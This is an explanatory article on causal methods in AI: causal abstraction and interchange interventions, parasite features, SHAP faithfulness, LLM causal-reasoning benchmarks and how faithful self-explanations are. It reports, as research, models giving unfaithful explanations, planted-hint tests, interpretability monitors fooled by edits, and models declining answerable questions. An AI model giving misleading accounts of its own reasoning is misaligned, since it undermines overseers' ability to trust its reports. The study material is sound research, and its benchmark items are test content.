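Each variable of the simple model must correspond to its own set of activations, without overlap, and a rule must translate the values of those activations into values of the variable. Some activations may be left over. The two models must also agree about interventions. Let i be an edit to the network L, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the simple model H. If "Run" gives the values of all a model's variables and τ translates the network's values into the simple model's, then

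τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

must hold for every edit that has a counterpart. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

In the invented network, N can correspond to A and B together, with (1, 1) meaning plural and (−1, −1) meaning singular. Setting N to singular in the simple model gives "is", and so does setting A and B to −1 in the network, where the score is −3. The simple model and the network also agree for the other combinations.

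Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy the activations that correspond to N from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output matches the simple model's output after the same swap. The proportion of swaps that match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. In practice, researchers working with large language models aim for an approximate match, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

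The test is more demanding when the simple model has intermediate steps. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects as input and should output "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" otherwise. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a small handwritten network that does this. For the first pair, it computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 exactly when the objects are the same. If these two numbers encode whether the first pair matches, copying them from a run where it matches into a run where it differs should reverse the answer, whatever the second pair is.

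The individual activations of a trained network rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. In earlier experiments on this task, Geiger and others found no set of individual activations in a trained network that passed the test. They found a match after rotating the layer's coordinates, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of activations, such as A + B and A − B, instead of by A and B. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network after some such translation from a suitable class.

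An abstraction can also be useful when it fits imperfectly. Suppose A and B both equal 1 for "The key to the cabinets", and the network wrongly writes "are". A natural description is that the network misrepresented the subject as plural. A more complicated model, whose variable is "plural, or singular and followed by a plural noun", might fit the network exactly and leave no mistake to explain. Geiger and colleagues point out that describing errors as misrepresentations depends on preferring some abstractions, perhaps for their simplicity, to others that fit better.

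### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Everything now depends on which translations are suitable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network under five conditions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
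- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted mapping can look up that input, compute whatever the algorithm would compute, and store the result in a new coordinate. After a swap, it can look up the answer the algorithm would give and choose activations that make the later layers produce it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry in philosophy, arguing that loose accounts of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation.

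Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem, because the mappings also worked on networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the two names. Sutter and colleagues used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible mappings aligned the algorithm with all of them. The alignment was perfect even before training, when the parameters were still random, so a perfect alignment does not show that a network can do the task.

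One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear mappings. During the largest model's training, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that linear mappings reveal something about the network. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. The restriction also assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite a small network, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that does.

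Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the network handles the order of names in general. This test is useful, but a mapping can pass a weak version of it, since the perfect scores on random networks also came from sentences the mapping had not seen.

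### Parasite features

Linear mappings can mislead too. In the invented network, C and D can be replaced with two new coordinates, C + D and C − D. Both equal 1 for the keys sentence and −1 for the key sentence. Copying only C + D from the singular sentence into the plural one makes the new coordinates −1 and 1, so C = 0 and D = −1. The score falls from 3 to −1, and the network writes "is". The swap also works in the other direction, so C + D passes the interchange test perfectly. Yet in the unedited network, the later layers ignore C, and D never changes.

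Makelov and colleagues called results of this kind "interpretability illusions" in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that an edit is not wrong merely because it involves directions the later layers ignore, since a genuine representation may lie partly in them. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that this reply does not cover. Suppose C recorded whether the subject was a woman (1) or a man (−1). Copying C + D from a sentence about a woman into one about a man would set D to 1 and change the verb from "is" to "are". The network would appear to use plural verbs for women, although it has never used gender to choose a verb.

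They prove that an invertible linear mapping can create such a "parasite feature" whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. They also found one in a real language model, where a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation linked the subject's gender to the verb's grammatical number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

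A more plausible example than that rule comes from a model that adds two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. The same kind of mapping seemed to find this carried one inside the model. Copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated. But they could also use the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one to change answers by amounts other than ten, whereas a real carry always changes the answer by ten.

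For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction in the layer that separated singular from plural sentences lined up with the direction that changed the verb, but for the two parasite features these directions were at right angles. High interchange accuracy is therefore better evidence when researchers also show that the network's activations vary along the edited direction when no one intervenes.

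### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often call a set of components that produces some behaviour a "circuit". Joshi and colleagues argue that finding a circuit does not justify calling it "the" mechanism. A patching experiment typically shows that changing a set of components shifts the output on average over the tested inputs. Calling the set the mechanism suggests that the behaviour would fail without it and that no other set could produce it.

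Neither suggestion is true of A. A gives the right verb in every sentence when B is removed, and B does the same when A is removed, so each is a complete circuit for the task. A program that searches for a small circuit would return one of them, and which one may depend on where it started. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignments with a simple causal model are not unique either. The variable N can correspond to A alone, to A and B together, or to the parasitic C + D, and each choice passes the interchange test.

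The evidence may not determine what the features are. A researcher might find that A and B together predict the verb and conclude that the network has two number features. A description in terms of A + B and A − B predicts the verb equally well, but it suggests one number feature and one that is always zero. The evidence fixes the plane that the two activations span, but not the axes within it. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable descriptions an equivalence class. Sentences in which A and B differ could help to narrow this class.

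A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features, is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look for a human description of each feature. Many different lists can rebuild the activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not show that the original network uses those features. A description that predicts when a feature is active does not show this either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure.

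### Can one verify a counterfactual about a network?

Joshi and colleagues also write that counterfactual claims about a network "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching in those activations carries out only the action step of the three-step counterfactual method, and that the abduction step must also infer whatever else about the model's internal state led to "Paris".

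This is too pessimistic for a deterministic network, where the input and parameters determine every activation and leave nothing for abduction to infer. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the fifth layer's activations replaced and observe the output. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the researcher also needs the random numbers from the original run, which the software can record. The result holds for this prompt in this model. Joshi and colleagues also treat whether a component was necessary for a particular output as a counterfactual question, and rerunning the network answers it too. A was not necessary for "are" in the keys sentence, because the network still writes "are" when A is 0.

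The warning does apply to averages, since a patch that changes the output for most prompts may still fail to change it for the prompt in question. But anyone can check that by running the experiment on that prompt.

The difficulty arises again when the question is about a concept. Suppose another part of the invented network uses only B to choose between "it" and "they" later in the sentence, and we ask what the network would have output if it had encoded the keys as singular.

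| Edit | Verb | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to −1 | is | they |
| Set A and B to −1 | is | it |
| Copy C + D from the singular sentence | is | they |

Each row is exact, and anyone can check it by running the network. The question about the concept still has two answers, because "encoded as singular" does not specify which numbers to change. All three edits would have passed a test of the verb alone. Changing "keys" to "key" and running the network again would avoid this choice, but it would answer a question about a different input.

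On this reading, Joshi and colleagues are right about most of the counterfactuals people care about, such as what a model would have done if it had not regarded a request as harmful. The obstacle is translating activations into concepts. It already affects interventional questions, because setting grammatical number to singular is no better defined for a thousand sentences than for one.

### The pragmatic reply

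This may not matter if the tools work. In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards their final goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Someone who only wants the invented network to write "is" can subtract 1 from D without caring what D represents. Joshi and colleagues themselves list successes of this kind. For example, concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program improved grandmasters' play, and steering vectors can make a model refuse requests.

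They argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail in real use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge whose effects disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A monitor based on C would detect plural subjects perfectly in ordinary text. If someone edited A and B, the monitor would still report a plural subject while the network wrote "is".

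The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a good proxy task would include such cases. The pragmatic view is strongest where failures do little harm and are easy to notice, because researchers can then keep testing. It is weaker for rare, dangerous situations that no proxy reproduces, because there researchers can be confident in a method only if they know why it works.

### Feature scores compared with measured effects

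Editing features directly takes a lot of computation when a network has tens of thousands of them, so researchers would like to use feature attributions as a shortcut. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution scores predict the effects of edits. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that describes its seventh layer with 32,768 features.

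They trained probes on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed SHAP scores (Shapley values) for each feature's contribution to a probe's output. Then they edited the features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For the main comparison, they used 116 features that were active reasonably often and had some weight in the simpler probe.

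A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the features in the same order as their measured effects, and 0 would mean no relation. For the average scores, the results were:

| | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The scores only weakly predicted which features mattered and did not predict whether a feature made "wonderful" more or less likely. For the neural-network probe, SHAP and two other scoring methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among methods is not evidence that they have found the causally important features.

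The study shows less about SHAP itself, because the scores explain the probe, while the edits measure effects in GPT-2. A feature like C could have a large weight in a probe and a correctly large score but no effect on the next word. The three methods may agree simply because they all explain the same probe.

Sampling noise also contributed to the result for direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the scored sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both groups at random from the same reviews, so this difference, including its sign, is mostly noise. The probe's weights, which do not depend on the difference, predicted direction best. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than average scores did, but even among active features their correlations with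 the effects of ablation were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outranked one whose activation had not about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was only 52%, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect individually. They warn that some feature may still carry the sentiment even when an ablation has no effect.

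## Asking a language model what would happen

Anyone can ask a language model a causal question in ordinary words, without supplying a graph or data. The question may be about the world, such as whether a supplement would help someone sleep, or about the model itself. For example, if the model has just recommended refusing a loan, the applicant might ask it whether a higher income would have changed the recommendation. Anyone who can run the model again with a higher income can check the reply.

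### Causal facts in text

Countries that eat more chocolate per person tend to have more Nobel laureates per person. A program given only these figures cannot determine whether chocolate helps people win prizes. A language model can answer that national wealth probably explains both, because people have written about this correlation.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models get causal questions right by repeating causal statements from their training text. In the paper's example, a researcher could measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature. A model trained on an encyclopedia that states this conclusion can repeat it without having inferred anything, and it will repeat false statements just as readily. The paper concludes that such models "talk causality" but are not causal.

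Some researchers go further and appeal to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which associations almost never determine the effects of interventions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) infers that any system trained only on observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference" (association). It includes nearly all current language models in this group.

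The theorem does not rule out correct causal answers from a language model, because it concerns data on the variables in question, such as chocolate and prizes. A report of a clinical trial is observational data about what people write, but it contains the result of an intervention, and a textbook may contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. Zečević and colleagues describe this as a "loop hole" in the theorem. They even count a model as causal for a given question if it can supply the right causal fact, wherever the fact came from.

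Their argument is still persuasive as a claim about the limits of such knowledge. A model that could only repeat text from its training data would fail on a causal system that nobody had described, so researchers test language models on invented systems.

### How CLadder builds a question

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has four parts: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query at one of Pearl's three levels, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. The text usually gives the language model the graph and the probabilities it needs, and the answer is always yes or no.

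Here is an item of this type with made-up numbers. Age affects whether people take a supplement and whether they sleep well, and the supplement also affects sleep. Half of the people are younger. Of the younger people, 80% take the supplement, compared with 20% of the older ones. The shares who sleep well are:

| | Without the supplement | With the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 10% | 40% |
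| Younger people | 90% | 70% |

The same numbers support a question at each level.

- **Association:** Are people who take the supplement more likely to sleep well? Four fifths of them are younger, so 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% sleep well. Among the others, the figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The answer is yes.
- **Intervention:** Would more people sleep well if everyone took it than if nobody did? Back-door adjustment for age gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% with the supplement and 50% without it. The answer is yes, though the gain is much smaller than the association suggests.
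- **Counterfactual:** Would the people who took it have been more likely to sleep well if they had not? Their age mix stays the same, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% would have slept well, compared with the actual 64%. The answer is again yes: the supplement harmed this group on average, although it would help the population as a whole.

The question here includes the causal assumptions, so the hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out a correct answer. The language model has to identify the calculation that answers the question and do it correctly.

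### Scores and shortcuts

Early models did little better than guessing. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites the original results, in which GPT-4 answered between 61% and 63% of questions correctly at each level. Recent models do far better. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software. The table averages their results by level. "With reasoning" means the model could work through intermediate steps before answering.

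| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 97% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 84% | 91% | 82% |
| Random forest | 92% | 96% | 79% |

(Clarke and colleagues assign three of the ten question types to different levels. Here, for example, questions about people who actually received a treatment count as counterfactual.)

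A model might recognise the variables in a question and answer from memory. Replacing the variables' names tests for this. *Caliper* (2026) did so with five small open models, and their accuracy on intervention questions fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 62% to 52%, which is close to guessing. Larger models do not seem to depend on the names. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on CLadder questions with nonsense words and 95% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense.

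Even when the names are invented, a model may have learned how the CLadder software builds questions, because the software and its sample questions have been public since 2023. The random forest in the table shows how much this can help. Clarke and colleagues trained it on superficial features, such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and whether certain words occur. It had no information about causal graphs but still got 87% right overall. In some questions, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect", and the correlation given is irrelevant.

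Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions. Deleting the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. When probabilities were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, even though the answers could not be calculated. GPT-5.2 was very sensitive to wording. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy on one question from 100% to about zero. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned superficial patterns from exposure to CLadder data.

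Their evidence shows that a high score on CLadder proves little, but it does not show that the models cannot reason causally. A reader can often guess part of a missing graph from the remaining probabilities, because each one names the variables it depends on. The results by question type also suggest that shortcuts are not the whole explanation. On questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, the random forest scored 99% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 89%. On counterfactual questions that use fixed rules instead of probabilities, the forest scored 49%, about chance, and GPT-5.5 scored 94%. If GPT-5.5 relied on the same shortcuts as the forest, it should have done well and badly on the same types of question, though it may have learned subtler shortcuts.

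Clarke and colleagues also point to a second benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), on which every leading model scored about 50%. Its questions use invented words and take the form "X causes V and V causes Y. Would Y occur if not X?" This result is hard to interpret. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, as several models did in the original tests. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 53% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt led it through the causal steps. The wording is also ambiguous, because "X causes V" does not say whether V could happen without X.

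### Harder questions

A question can sound causal without requiring causal reasoning. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, generated questions from random causal models and found that 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions had the same answer as a simpler, lower-level calculation. If nothing confounds a treatment, for instance, its effect is the difference between two observed rates. They filtered out many of these questions. On the resulting test, where most answers are numbers, GPT-5.4-mini scored 53% on association, 46% on intervention and 39% on counterfactuals.

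Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, wrote questions that require abduction, which means inferring hidden background factors from what happened. One of their short programs draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes an input x. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r·x otherwise. If the program returned −4 for x = 10, what would it have returned for x = 20? Since r − 10 = −4, r was 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120.

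The interventional version of the question includes the value of r. The accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken, was 25–40% lower when they had to infer r themselves. The comparison separates abduction, the step of inferring r, from the ability to follow the program.

No such generator covers the open-ended questions that people ask in conversation. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on these questions, which require tracing consequences through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect, and all the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

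### When the model can run code

In these tests the language model had to do the calculations itself. A model that can write and run code could solve the puzzle about r by trying all seven values, keeping those that give −4 for x = 10, and rerunning the program with x = 20. With a table of data, it can carry out back-door adjustment exactly, but it still has to decide what to adjust for and whether the data can answer the question.

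Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models on these decisions in *CausalDS*. Their software samples a new causal model, generates data from it and has a language model write a story that matches the causal graph. The model under test reads the story, analyses the data with its own programs and submits an answer, which may be that the answer cannot be determined. In many of the datasets, noisy measurements replace important variables.

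In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. Economists would call the subsidy an instrument, because it affects erosion only through irrigation. They often use instruments to estimate effects, but this requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Without such an assumption, the data do not determine the average effect, so the correct response is to decline to estimate it.

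The table shows how five of the models did on the harder of two exams. It covers answers such as "yes", "positive" or "not determinable", but not numerical estimates.

| Model | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41% | 53% |

All twelve models identified the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, and eleven made no mistakes on the answerable intervention questions they attempted. The models differed in how well they judged whether a question could be answered. On the hard exam's stories with an instrument, GPT-6 Astra was right every time, while the others were right between 30% and 83% of the time. Their errors usually came from claiming to know an effect that the data did not determine.

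Models also often made the opposite mistake of declining to answer a question that could be answered. Some stories had the same structure as the example of smoking, tar and cancer, where researchers can work out the effect despite a hidden common cause. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were right on more than 80% of these, but the average across all models was 41% because many declined to answer.

A model could choose the right analysis and still produce a poor estimate. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on the intervention questions in the table, but its typical numerical error on them was about seven times as large. All the models were also overconfident, with 95% intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was in roughly the right place but too narrow. Programming errors were the least common kind of failure.

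Two other benchmarks separate choosing an analysis from carrying it out. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real datasets and scores the plan and the estimate separately. *CausalVerify* (2026) makes the model commit to a plan before receiving the data. It also replaces the model's plan with a correct one to test whether the model can carry it out.

### Asking the model about itself

When an applicant asks a language model whether a higher income would have changed its recommendation, the model writes a reply without processing the form again with a higher income. The reply may not match what a second run would produce.

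In 2023, Yanda Chen and others proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed questions. They called this counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets the test out in two phases. Let x be the original question, y the model's answer, e its explanation and x′ the changed question. An observer P, who may be a person or another language model, makes two predictions of the model's answer to x′:

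ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

The researchers then give the model x′. The explanation is useful to the extent that the second prediction is right more often than the first. Without the first prediction as a baseline, an explanation would get credit for answers that anyone could have guessed. The observer also has to predict the model's mistakes, so the instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) warn against assuming that the model will answer correctly.

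An explanation can be helpful because it reveals what the model knows about the subject, even if it doesn't name the cause of the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) tests for causes more directly. It changes one concept in the question at a time, measures how much each change affects the answers, and checks whether the explanations mention the concepts with the largest effects. Suppose changing an applicant's name alters a model's recommendation in 30% of cases, and changing the applicant's income alters it in 5%. If the explanations always cite income and never the name, they are plausible but misleading. Matton and colleagues found unfaithful explanations in tests of three language models on two sets of questions.

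A model can also propose the change itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited text in a separate conversation. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general.

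In many experiments, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and ask whether the model would have answered differently without it. Success with hints may not carry over to other questions. Hase and Potts trained models to give explanations that make their answers easier to predict. The gain was 35 percentage points for planted hints but only 2 points for a more general set of changes.

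In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for causes that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a second language model pick out odd behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names had caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the researchers renamed them a and b.

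They used such experiments to build questions of the form "would this edit change your behaviour?" The correct answer was yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Training on these questions made models much better at predicting their own behaviour, even on new kinds of prompts. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

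Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of special access. Earlier experiments with hints gave mixed results. Tools that translate a model's activations into words or lists of features did not help an observer either. Their output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

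Training models to explain their behaviour freely was less successful than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak observers make predictions but misled strong ones, because their specific, confident claims about edits were often wrong.

### What a correct answer shows

A single correct answer is weak evidence of causal reasoning. In the supplement example, a model could get the intervention question right by noticing that 40% is more than 10% in the first row of the table. Changing the age mix would expose this shortcut. If a share p of the population is younger, the effect of giving everyone the supplement is

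0.3(1 − p) − 0.2p = 0.3 − 0.5p,

which is positive when p is below 60% and negative when it is above. A model that does the calculation will change its answer at 60%, while one that uses the shortcut will always say yes. This is the same kind of evidence that Richens and Everitt used to recover an agent's causal model from its decisions under changed conditions.

A language model that passes many such tests can use a causal model it is given, but it may not have a correct one for real supplements. If it recommends a supplement without being given any figures, its advice is based on what people have written, and the user needs to know whether that includes good trials or only surveys of people who chose to take the supplement. If nobody has studied the supplement, the language model can't work out the missing facts just because it handles invented examples well.

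A language model's skill also cannot remove the limits on individual counterfactuals. If an older person took the supplement and slept well, the chance that they would have slept well without it is between 0% and 25%, based on the figures in the table. Narrowing that range would require a further assumption.

When a user asks a model how it would have answered a different prompt, they can check the prediction by running the model on that prompt. A correct prediction does not show that the reply depended on whatever produced the model's first answer, since an outside observer with the same evidence may predict equally well. Where a second run is possible, it is also a better source than the model's prediction. People most need a model's own account when no change to the prompt would settle the question, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, and in those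 cases they cannot check the account with a second run.

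## How authors and readers turn explanations into causal claims

A correct explanation can mislead someone who mistakes it for the answer to a different question. Suppose a program predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000 a year, but would have predicted more if he had owned an office plant. Anyone who advises Tom to buy a plant has mistaken a fact about the program for a fact about the world. People also mistake an average effect for the effect in an individual case, or one sufficient cause for the only cause. The evidence is strongest for the first of these mistakes, because researchers have studied it in experiments and in a count of published papers.

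### Advice based on a predicted salary

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants rated nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as an office plant, or were more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one, such as a penthouse flat.

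One group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone then gave each factor two ratings from 0 to 100. The first, which concerns prediction, was whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more. The second, which Tešić and Hahn used to measure beliefs about causes, was whether they would recommend the factor to Tom in the hope of raising his salary.

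People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend the factors than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes but not about predictors. The explanations made no significant difference for the degree and the sector Tom worked in, which people tended to recommend anyway.

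The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an η² of 0.03, which means that the group a person was in accounted for about 3% of the variation in the recommendations, and they describe the experiment as underpowered. That figure also points to a weakness in the analysis. It matches the standard formula only if each of the 837 ratings (nine from each of 93 people) counts as independent:

η² = (H − 2) / (837 − 3) = 25/834 ≈ 0.03,

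where H = 27 is the test statistic for the recommendations. One person's nine ratings probably resemble one another, since some people give advice more freely than others, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The lack of a significant difference in expectations doesn't show that the explanations left them unchanged, either.

A small rise in the recommendations can be reasonable, because learning that two things go together is some evidence, however weak, that one causes the other. This defence is weaker for the penthouse, since people usually rent one because they already earn a lot.

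A second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants in six groups, half of which also read a warning. The warning said that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor may be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. For participants who saw explanations, it added that the explanations also described correlations. The warned group that was told nothing about AI read a general version of the warning. The table compares how willing the groups were to recommend the factors.

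| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Prediction only, against no mention of AI | < 0.001 |
| Explanation, against prediction only | 0.02 |
| Explanation with warning, against explanation without | 0.01 |
| Explanation with warning, against prediction only without warning | 0.63 |
| Explanation with warning, against no mention of AI with warning | 0.002 |

(These values come from the full table in the preprint by Tešić and Hahn. Their main text attaches the 0.02 to the first comparison instead.)

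The warning lowered the recommendations of people who saw explanations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. The warned group was still more willing to recommend the factors than people who had heard nothing about AI. The warning seems to have removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of learning that an AI system used the factors. Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for the warning. If their second analysis also treated each rating as independent, the values of 0.01 and 0.02 are fragile.

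The second experiment is a replication by the same researchers with the same materials. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for topics people know less about, but they tested only salaries. Their participants also gave advice to an imaginary friend, with no consequences for themselves.

Other psychologists have compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which use the word "because". Greta Warren and others found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations and trusted the program more, but that both kinds helped them equally to predict its decisions. In later experiments, an app classified people as over or under the alcohol limit for driving. For example, the causal explanation for a man under the limit was that he had a full stomach, and the counterfactual one was that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk without eating.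 Participants rated the counterfactual version as more helpful, though it did not make them better at predicting the app's decisions. But it improved their accuracy more than the causal version did when they had to judge for themselves who was over the limit.

People can therefore learn something about the world from an explanation of a program, at least when the program is right. These experiments included no questions about what anyone should change, so they neither confirm nor contradict the results about Tom.

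### Explanations as evidence in published research

Researchers also draw conclusions about the world from explanations of a program. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, which approximates a program near one case with a simple linear model. Roughly 77 of the papers (about 42.5%) treated the explanations as evidence about the data rather than about the program. One used SHAP scores to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer, and another used them to find what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. A third recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

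Some of these readings may not be causal. "Guests who rate the breakfast highly are more satisfied" is a claim about the world, but it describes an association. The 42.5% is the share of papers that moved from claims about the program to claims about the world, so the share that made a causal claim may be lower.

Reading an explanation as a causal claim is risky even when the model predicts well. Wang and colleagues generated data from known relationships, trained models on that data and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The explanations were often right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model was accurate. The main source of error in the data was correlation between features. Errors also arose because equally accurate models can rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

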